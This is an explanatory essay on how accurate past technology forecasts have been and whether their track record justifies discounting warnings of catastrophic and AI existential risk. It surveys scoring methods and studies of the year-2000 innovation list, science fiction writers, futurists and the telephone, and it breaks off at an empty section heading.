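# The track record of technology forecasts about social impact, and what it implies for estimates of catastrophic risk

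## What is the argument from failed technology forecasts?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will develop, when they will arrive, and how they will affect people's lives. Engineers, government committees, journalists and novelists have published such forecasts for well over a century. Much of what they predicted turned out wrong, and researchers have since compared some of these forecasts with what happened, a method called retrospective scoring.

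Some of the forecasts were warnings of disaster. The largest disasters have names of their own: a global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Nobody can check a warning of human extinction against earlier human extinctions, so people look for indirect evidence on how far to trust it. One obvious place to look is the record of earlier predictions about technology. The argument from failed forecasts starts from that record and has four steps:

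1. Forecasts of what new technologies would do to society have mostly failed.
2. A warning that a technology will cause a catastrophe is a forecast of that kind.
3. So such warnings deserve little weight.
4. So people may set aside catastrophes that have only a small probability.

The philosopher Don Howard made nearly this argument in *Apocalyptomania* (2017), responding to Elon Musk, who had told US state governors that artificial intelligence (AI) is an existential risk. Howard calls the record of predicting how technology changes human life "wretched", which is step 1. He also calls it absurd to let a tiny chance of extinction outweigh every possible benefit, which is close to step 4. He never quite states step 3, but it seems to be his reason for bringing up the record.

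The argument from failed forecasts is easy to confuse with other reasons for worrying less about catastrophe. For example, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that other harms from AI are as important as extinction and much more urgent. (This Howard is Jeremy Howard of the organisation fast.ai, who has no connection to the philosopher's post.) Their case doesn't depend on how accurate past forecasts were.

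### Lowering an estimate and ignoring a risk

Someone can accept step 3 without step 4, or step 4 without step 3. Lowering an estimate means reducing a probability because its source is unreliable, whereas ignoring a risk means giving it no weight in a decision even though its probability is above zero.

Lowering the probability of a risk and ignoring the risk lead to different expected values. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an engineer says that a planned chemical plant has a 2% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 deaths. A reviewer who thinks the engineer's past estimates were poor cuts the probability to 0.2%, which reduces the expected loss to 20 deaths. A stronger containment building may still be worth buying, depending on its price. A manager who ignores the risk sets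 the probability to zero, which makes the building not worth buying at any price.

A bad record alone supports only the reviewer's position. If one in fifty warnings of some type had come true, a new warning of that type would start with a probability of 2%, which is alarming for a catastrophe even though it reflects a poor success rate. To reach step 4, the argument needs something more, such as a reason to think that the lowered probability is too close to zero to justify any available precaution, or a rule that decisions should not respond to very small or badly founded probabilities. Howard relies on such a rule because he thinks an infinite loss would otherwise outweigh every other consideration.

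The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should stop using published probabilities of extinction from AI and choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. They suspect that the published probabilities are too high but do not offer a lower one, and they say explicitly that they do not want governments to do nothing. Their argument is about what a probability can justify in public, and it leaves open how large the risk is.

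### Four kinds of forecast

Step 1 is about social effects, but only some of the famous failed technology forecasts concerned them. The car is a good example because people made several quite different predictions about it at about the same time.

A capability forecast is a prediction that a device or technique will exist, or reach a stated performance, by a stated date. Cars in 1900 were clumsy and smelly. The novelist H. G. Wells (1902) predicted in *Anticipations* that engineers would "very speedily" produce a light, quiet and powerful engine fit for ordinary roads, and that private motor carriages would cover three hundred miles or more in a day. He was right about the machine, but "very speedily" is too vague to score strictly.

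A date forecast is a prediction of when something will happen, and it can be wrong even if the thing eventually happens. Wells imagined an English reader of 1910 learning from magazines that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of special motor roads, with opposing traffic kept separate and bridges in place of level crossings. He described motorways fairly accurately but expected them decades too early.

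An adoption forecast says how many people will use a technology. The magazine *True West* reports that the *Literary Digest* declared in 1899 that the horseless carriage would "never come into as common use as the bicycle". The United States then had about ten million bicycles and 3,200 registered cars, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* (*True West* puts the cars at 4,000). The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997) gives 8,000 cars for 1900, 458,377 for 1910, 8.1 million for 1920 and 23.0 million for 1930. The count passed ten million, about the number of bicycles in 1899, in 1922. Whether a forecast in 1900 that cars would be common within ten years was right therefore depends on what "common" meant, but a forecast of thirty years was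 right by almost any definition.

A social-effect forecast is a prediction of what a technology will do to work, politics, health, war or daily life once people use it. For the car, the standard example is the suburb. Wells reasoned that people will spend at most about an hour travelling each way between home and work. On foot, this limits a city to a radius of about four miles. Horses stretch it to six or eight, and a cheap train at thirty miles an hour stretches it to thirty. Wells expected much faster travel than that by 2000, and concluded that a Londoner would be able to choose a home almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. (He derived this from faster transport in general, trains and buses included, so it is not purely a forecast about cars.)

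He correctly predicted that cities would spread out. *Sprawl and Urban Growth* (Glaeser and Kahn, 2003) concludes that sprawl is the unavoidable product of car-based living, not of explicit government policy or bad planning. But he overestimated how far cities would spread, since in 2000 the fastest train from Exeter to London still took well over an hour.

The suburb forecast depended on a good engine, but also on the one-hour limit holding, fares staying low, and people wanting gardens more than theatres and shops. Wells admitted that he had earlier predicted the opposite, a London of gigantic tenements and moving walkways, by extrapolating its past growth. He made the reverse mistake about flying. He was right about the capability, believing that flying would work, but wrong about its social effect, thinking it improbable that it would ever seriously change transport.

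Anyone who uses the record has to separate overlooked technologies from false alarms, which are warnings of serious harm that would not have happened even if no one had acted to prevent it. Howard's longest list of failures comes from a 1937 US government report that did not anticipate radar, antibiotics or computers. Such omissions are little evidence of whether people who do predict a harm tend to be wrong.

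Step 2 has a similar problem, because a warning of catastrophe usually combines several kinds of forecast. Someone who warns that an engineered virus could kill a billion people is claiming that a laboratory will be able to make it, that somebody will release it, and that health services will fail to contain it. The record of social-effect forecasts is mostly relevant to the second and third claims. A biologist may have much better grounds for the first.

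### Reference classes and base rates

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument from a base rate. A base rate is how often an event occurred within a reference class, which is the set of past cases that a new case is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of car insurance. An insurer takes the drivers in one city as the reference class, perhaps narrows it by age or type of car, and uses their accident rate to estimate the risk for a new customer. Different choices of class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

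In other cases, it is less clear how to use the past record. In an earlier post on risk analysis, Howard gives the example of oil transport by rail. Railways once carried little oil and then began to carry a great deal, and he doubts that the sparse accident record from the early period scales up in any clear way. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting for twenty years, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still class the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and each class might have its own base rate.

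People who make the argument from failed forecasts place a new warning in the class of past forecasts about technology's social effects, which has a low success rate. This choice is defensible, but other classes are possible. One is the narrower class of past warnings that a technology would cause mass death, whose success rate might be higher or lower. One could also ignore forecasts and count how often technologies able to kill large numbers of people have done so. Someone who rejects step 2 usually thinks one of these other classes is a better comparison.

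### How to score a forecast

Saying that forecasts "mostly failed" has a clear meaning for yes-or-no predictions, but not for probabilities such as 10%, which is how many estimates of catastrophic risk are expressed. Forecasters who work with probabilities measure accuracy in other ways.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single one provides almost no evidence.

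The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Take a forecast of 10%:

- If the event does not happen, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.
- If the event happens, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

A forecaster who gives 10% to ten events, of which one happens, gets an average Brier score of (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. If she had said 0% every time, she would have scored 0 on nine questions and 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.10. Lower scores are better, so her honest 10% forecasts do slightly better than forecasts of 0%.

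The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0 and everything else is negative. Its main difference from the Brier score is in how it treats near-certainty that proves wrong, as these values (with natural logarithms) show:

| Probability given to the event | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
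| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

When an event happens, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance from one who gave it 0%. The logarithmic score gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no success on other questions can offset. The *Literary Digest*'s "never", taken literally, would be a 0% forecast. If the magazine had given the car a 5% chance of overtaking the bicycle, its penalty would have been large but finite.

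This matters for step 1 because a failed yes-or-no prediction is a different kind of evidence from a 5% forecast of an event that did not happen. If someone says that a technology will cause a famine by a certain year and it doesn't, the prediction was false. Even if "will" meant only 95%, the Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.9025. If someone gives the famine a 5% chance and it does not happen, the outcome they thought most likely has occurred, and the score is 0.0025, about 360 times lower.

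Suppose a person equally trusts a forecaster who put the chance of famine that year at 5% and a sceptic who put it at 0.1%. A year without famine should change this person's mind only slightly. The forecaster gave that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the person's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999), or about 49%.

A long run of predicted disasters that didn't happen would be stronger evidence than a single case. But if a forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty independent disasters, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if all her estimates are correct. It takes 59 such disasters before that chance drops below 5%. A list of a dozen catastrophes that didn't happen is therefore strong evidence against people who said they would, but very weak evidence against people who gave each of them a 5% chance.

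## How accurate were past forecasts of the technology itself?

Published success rates for individual forecasters range from 3% to 86%, even though capability forecasts should be the easiest kind to check, since a device either exists by a given date or does not. Two people who cited the same list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil disagreed this widely, with one putting his success rate at 86% and the other at 7%. Much of the spread comes from how people choose and judge the forecasts, so a success rate means little without a description of that procedure.

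### How retrospective scoring works

Retrospective scoring involves choosing a set of old forecasts, dropping those too vague to check, deciding how far off a date may be, and judging what happened. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) explained her rules in enough detail to show how each one affects the result. She worked at Bryce Space and Technology and did the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which long-range forecasts deserved its attention.

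Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents with forecasts at least ten years ahead, partly for their analytical rigour. They included *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations population projections and two NASA studies. Mullins used 16 of them because one only repeated other people's forecasts. This sample of serious institutional work would have a higher success rate than a list of famous blunders and a lower one than a list of famous successes.

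Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and discarded eight as too vague or otherwise unsuitable. The team interpreted the rest using a lexicon in which "soon" meant one to five years and "several" meant four to ten. "Will", "likely" and "probably" all counted as predictions that the event would happen, while statements using "may" and "could" did not count as forecasts. The team treated a probability of 40% or less as a prediction that the event would not happen. Under that rule, someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance is counted as correct whenever the disaster doesn't happen, so a success rate calculated this way can't test low-probability warnings.

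The team established the outcomes of only 435 of the remaining 761 forecasts. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast failed and 63% if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are hard to verify may well differ from the others. For the statistical tests, Mullins also removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors, all of them failures, which left 423.

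Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. She treated 2000 as the predicted date even when a forecast said "by the year 2000", so a forecast could be true as worded and still fail. If someone wrote in 1967 that a device would exist by 2000, and it appeared in 1985, the forecast failed because 1985 was earlier than the cutoff of about 1990.

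Judging whether forecasts came true also took interpretation. The team rated 22% of the verified forecasts as needing none, 37% as needing a little, and 41% as needing a moderate amount or a lot. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942, so the team suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

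The success rate also depends on how partial successes are counted. Of ten predictions from 2025 in the annual State of AI Report, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The success rate is 20% if only full hits count, 45% if partial hits get half credit, and 70% if they get full credit. Across all 69 graded forecasts on the report's *Predictions* page, the gap between the first two methods is smaller, with a rate of 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit.

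### The hundred innovations of 1967

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Hudson Institute researchers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains one of the best-known lists of capability forecasts. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the whole list. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains, eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds worked independently and rated each forecast from 1 to 5:

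- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": something that might still happen
- 4, "Oops": wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This mixes two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how much the prediction impressed the judges. If five judges say "Okay" and three say "Not Yet", the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true. If those five had been impressed enough to say "Bingo", the average would have been 1.75 and the forecast would have passed.

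About 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. Albright also sorted them into nine fields, such as health, defence, aerospace and materials. Computers and communication had the highest share of any field, with about 80% correct. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many applications for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and disagreed most about vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit".

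It's hard to say whether 45% is a good score. Muehlhauser points out that there is no baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to estimate the chances of the same 100 innovations. A list of safe predictions could have scored 100% without being informative.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess. They wrote that a responsible opinion could assign each innovation a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. His main evidence is their second list of 25 "substantially less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This gives odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If those were the less likely innovations, Kahn and Wiener must have put the original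 100 above 83%.

If Kahn and Wiener had given every innovation a 90% chance and 45% had arrived, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" starts at about 65%. Giving every innovation a 65% chance would have scored 0.29, still slightly worse than saying 50%.

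Kahn and Wiener called their book "a framework for speculation" and denied that it was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so a defender could object to scoring it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise includes the view that a forecast can be successful without being accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener's disclaimer covers the book's broad scenarios but not its list of innovations. That seems right, since they attached a level of confidence to the list.

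### Results by method and subject

Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book, including some about population and the labour force, and 12 of them succeeded, or 37.5%. Her main purpose was to compare forecasting methods:

| Method | Verified forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
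| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

Two other methods had only 15 forecasts between them. Mullins concludes that both kinds of trend analysis beat expert opinion, and the differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. But each method appears in only a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts come from one 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for the research organisation RAND, and all the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA study. The quantitative trend forecasts are largely about space technology and the growth of cities, and city populations change slowly. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect how easy each subject is to forecast.

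Mullins also concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but her data do not support this for expert opinion. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, while expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time after she removed the outliers. Her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so the lack of such a result for expert opinion does not show that the experts did better. The 21% figure is probably too high, though, because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years, and the team found a date of occurrence for only 236 of the 423 forecasts.

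Technology forecasts in this sample succeeded 37% of the time, which was near the middle of the range across subjects. Population forecasts had the highest success rate, at 41%, followed by natural resources at 40%. Energy and environment were at about 30%. Economic forecasts were clearly the worst, with 17 successes out of 91 (19%), though more than half of them relied on scenarios, which did fairly badly elsewhere too.

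Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), on which Mullins also worked, reported the same. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. If someone predicted a permanent Moon base for 1990, the average would leave that forecast out because there is still no actual date to compare it with. This makes forecasters look less prone to excessive optimism than they were. In Mullins's sample, the events that did happen came about six years earlier than experts had predicted, on average.

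The two studies seem to disagree about how much a forecast's time horizon affects its accuracy. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Mullins found almost no difference in success rates between forecasts of ten years (34%), 11–20 years (33%) and longer (36%). However, all the forecasts she assessed were long-range, and the 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast a margin of nine years on either side, compared with three for a ten-year forecast, so equal success rates mean that the longer forecasts were less precise.

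Forecasts of military technology have a somewhat better record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about the year 2020, and called their accuracy "respectably high". They used published work because forecasters discuss such distant horizons mostly in the open literature, even for weapons. They also warned that assessments by different research groups are hard to compare if the groups use different methods, a caution that applies to every percentage in this field.

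### The dispute over futurists

Institutional reports may not be the best guide to how well individual thinkers foresee a new technology. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. A common response was that past thinkers had predicted the future badly. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to check this by looking at predictions from three science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate predictions. The check covered only their non-fiction.

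In about eight weeks Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, extracted the predictions, and paid contractors to help score them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. The last column here counts those as failures:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases fail |
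| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

These totals include predictions about economics and culture. On purely technical predictions, Asimov had 11 right and 4 wrong, Clarke 85 and 82, and Heinlein 14 and 20. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

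Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" because many of the successes were not obvious. For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). On those rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 10 times and wrong 11, while Heinlein was right once and wrong 16 times. Arb's own summary, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

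The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about well-known futurists. He scored the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, leaving out several whose predictions were too vague to check. He says he graded generously, giving credit even when a prediction came true for a different reason than the futurist had given. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% (Luu read about half of his 1997 book), Kurzweil 7%, and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu thinks futurists earn their reputations by making many predictions and later mentioning only the good ones. Someone who makes 500 predictions with a 4% success rate has 20 successes to advertise.

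Kurzweil is the only futurist both sides discuss. In an article, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 Kurzweil predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, which gives the figure of 86%. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%. Karnofsky relies on two other assessments, of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. Of the predictions about 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those about 2019, almost three times as many were rated false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Karnofsky places this record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that a "weakly true" prediction is false as written, so counting it with the true ones inflates the result.

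Partial credit helped Kurzweil, as Luu says, but it can't account for most of the difference between the two surveys. Even if every ambiguous case counts as a failure, Arb's three writers score 28–40%, far above Luu's 3–10%. The choice of forecasters probably matters more. Kurzweil and Kaku built their books on the idea that progress would keep accelerating, so one mistake made many of their predictions wrong. Asimov made scattered guesses, including some that a technology would not arrive.

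Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but argues that they could still say interesting things that had a reasonable chance of being right. A 45% success rate on difficult predictions is enough to support that claim. Luu asks whether one should rely on a person's predictions, and extends his criticism to some present-day research on long-range risks. Someone could accept both sets of scores and conclude that these thinkers were useful for identifying what might happen but poor at estimating how likely it was.

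#### A prediction with three scores

Arb gave two points for a correct prediction, one for an ambiguous case and none for a wrong one. Around 1950, Heinlein predicted that "a giant radar net", run across the whole continent by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. Different assessments have judged this prediction correct, ambiguous and wrong.

Arb's data originally listed this prediction of Heinlein's as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein seemed to mean a central computer actively flying the planes, which nobody has built. Arb agreed and changed the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. In 1980 Heinlein wrote that such a system "ought to be built", which supports the reader's view, since he evidently did not think autopilots had fulfilled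 his prediction.

Everyone in this exchange agreed about how air traffic control works, but they disagreed about how much of the prediction's detail had to be right. The prediction was a success if it meant that computers would help to control aircraft, but a failure if it meant that one system would control all of them.

### Scoring by language models

Because this work is slow, researchers have started to give it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), tested two of them on a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. GPT-4o was inconsistent, finding between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs, while the newer o1 found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The four it missed included a space station and a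 return to the Moon, which Spicer thinks it had merged with similar predictions.

Agreement on seven out of ten is encouraging but weak evidence, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's. He expects more examples to raise agreement to about 90%. The model would then match Arb's graders more closely, but it would not necessarily be more accurate, because those graders were wrong about the radar net.

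By the end of the year, people were using such models on a larger scale. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, used GPT-5.1 to grade the foresight of commenters in December 2015 discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The results page, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), lists a cost of about $60 for grading 930 discussions. At that price, researchers could score every prediction in a large archive instead of only a few famous ones, which would largely remove the problem of selection. They would still have to decide how much error to allow and how to score partial successes.

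### What accurate forecasts had in common

Forecasts seem to be more accurate when there is a steady, measurable trend to follow. Quantitative trend analysis did best of the large groups in Mullins's sample, and Albright's panel gave its highest marks to forecasts about computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, although their data did not explain why. Chips improved at a fairly regular rate for decades, which plausibly explains the result for computers. A forecaster in 1967 could predict much of that progress by assuming the trend would continue, whereas human hibernation had no comparable trend.

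Forecasters can go wrong by assuming that a trend will last. Luu gives the example of the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 pointed to the rising speed of travel: 100 miles per hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958, and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards. Passengers today travel no faster than they did in 1970. Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a full year. According to Luu, the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rate of increase had been roughly constant or slowing since 1950.

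Luu thinks the forecasters who avoided such mistakes understood what was driving the trend. Around 2000, chip engineers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed, and universities taught this to undergraduates, while futurists kept extrapolating from past gains. His examples of good forecasters are mostly people writing about their own industry. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, and Luu scores them at 4.5 out of 9 as written, or 7 to 8 if roughly right answers count. Microsoft executives in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, though they gave too few dates to be scored properly.

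This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Luu picked these people from memory, knowing that they had often been right. He admits that this could bias the comparison. Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft executive, was wrong despite his inside knowledge when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Expert opinion also did poorly in Mullins's study, which seems to count against domain knowledge, but the RAND panel was predicting dates for advances such as general immunisation against viral and bacterial diseases, which depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made. An engineer who knows why chips are getting faster has more to go on than a biologist guessing when a breakthrough will come.

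The better forecasters in Luu's review also examined their mistakes. Yegge thought readers had scored his predictions too generously, and Microsoft discussed in internal memos what it had failed to foresee about its own products. Kurzweil, by contrast, kept using the same method after most of his checkable predictions had failed. Over about 15 years, he pushed back his date for unlimited life expectancy by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

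## How accurate were past forecasts of what technology would do to society?

Forecasts of what a technology would do to society seem to have come true less often than forecasts of the technology itself. The most direct evidence is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared 1,556 predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change.

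"Significantly" is a statistical term here, so the gap may be modest. If the predictions split evenly between devices and effects, and about 40% came true, a gap of five percentage points would be enough. The usual test also treats each prediction as independent, which is doubtful when journalists and inventors read and repeat each other.

Forecasts of social effects are less accurate than forecasts of devices partly because a device usually has to exist, and people have to use it, before it can have the predicted effect. Suppose that half of all predicted devices appear, that 80% of those catch on as expected, and that the expected effect follows in 80% of those cases. Then 50% of the device forecasts succeed, but only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of the effect forecasts do, even though the forecasters were fairly good at the last two steps.

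Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. This seems to conflict with Luu's view that people forecast best about their own industry, although Luu picked his examples from memory and Wise did not. In Wise's study, predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

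Other writers have reached a similar view without counting forecasts. In 2018 the historian Jill Lepore reread *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of predictions that the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968. She concluded that people had invented most of the expected machines, but with "consequences wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on much wider reading, says past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. The post describes these findings as impressions and says a systematic survey would be nice to have.

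Forecasts of adoption also have a bad reputation. In the best-known review, Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes*, only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. The article describes them as forecasts that "promised bright futures and went nowhere", which suggests that the sample overrepresents failures. Forecasters have also underestimated adoption. In 1981, the consultancy McKinsey expected the United States to have fewer than a million mobile phone users in 2001, according to Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, but there were about 130 million.

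### The telephone

The most detailed study of forecasts about a single technology concerns the telephone. In 1976, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for what people had written about the telephone's social effects, from its patenting in 1876 to the Second World War, and asked which forecasts had been right or wrong, and why. Pool published the first results in 1977 and a book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, in 1983.

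Elon University's history of the telephone summarises the forecasts in Pool's book. People expected the telephone to help democracy, let people move out of cities, take business from the postal service, change how wars are fought, assist doctors and the police, reduce loneliness and foster world peace. Many of the practical forecasts came true, and emergency services, for example, came to depend on the telephone. The grander ones did badly. Pool lists the forecast that the telephone would defeat crime among the failures, and the forecast of world peace clearly failed too. The forecast about the post was wrong for a very long time, because Americans kept sending more mail until the early 2000s.

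Some people expected the telephone to defeat crime, while others expected it to help criminals. Both had identified a real use, since the police could call for help and criminals could arrange a meeting, but neither could tell from this which effect would be larger. The telephone also had opposite effects on privacy. Early users often shared a line with other families, who could listen in, but calls also replaced many unannounced visits from neighbours and salesmen. Pool thought such opposite effects were typical of the telephone.

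According to Pool, the good forecasts came mainly from people who were developing the telephone and its business. In 1878, when many telephones still worked only in pairs on a private line, Bell described to investors a system in which wires from houses, shops and factories would meet at a central office that could connect any two of them. He also expected wires between cities. Pool thought developers forecast well because they had to combine technical analysis with market analysis, working out what the equipment could do, what it would cost and who would pay for it.

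William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, had the technical knowledge but misjudged the market. He said in 1878 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a reasonable description of Britain at the time, but he was comparing the telephone with the work messengers already did, and people turned out to want many more conversations than messengers could carry.

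One reason to be careful with Pool's explanation is that developers had unusual power to make their own forecasts come true. Theodore Vail, the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), promoted the idea of telephone service for everyone, and by 1907 his company had a near monopoly with which to build it. An outsider who understood the technology and the market equally well might have made less accurate forecasts.

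Developers were better at predicting the telephone system than its effect on society. John J. Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, wrote in 1891 that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, and he was right. He also wrote that a world telephone system would make a common language necessary and join all peoples "into one brotherhood". Few people can have known more about telephones than Carty, but he apparently assumed that people who can talk to each other will get along.

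The famous stories of people dismissing the telephone are weaker evidence than they seem. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, did turn down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, but the committee report said to have called the idea "idiotic" may be a later invention. Caslon Analytics gives similar warnings about two other often-quoted blunders, a patent official's claim that everything had already been invented and an IBM president's forecast of a world market for five computers. Lists of such blunders are reliable data only if someone has checked that each one happened.

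Some forecasters correctly predicted that people would want entertainment at home but were wrong about which device would provide it. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* explains that many people in the nineteenth century thought of the telephone as a way to broadcast. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the public entertainments of every city on earth. In Hungary, a telephone newspaper that began in 1893 gained more than six thousand subscribers, who could hear news, stock prices, concerts and plays. Radio later did the same thing more cheaply. A scorer would therefore mark Bellamy right for predicting that people would get such entertainment at home, but wrong if the forecast also had to name the right device.

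#### Judging effects after the event

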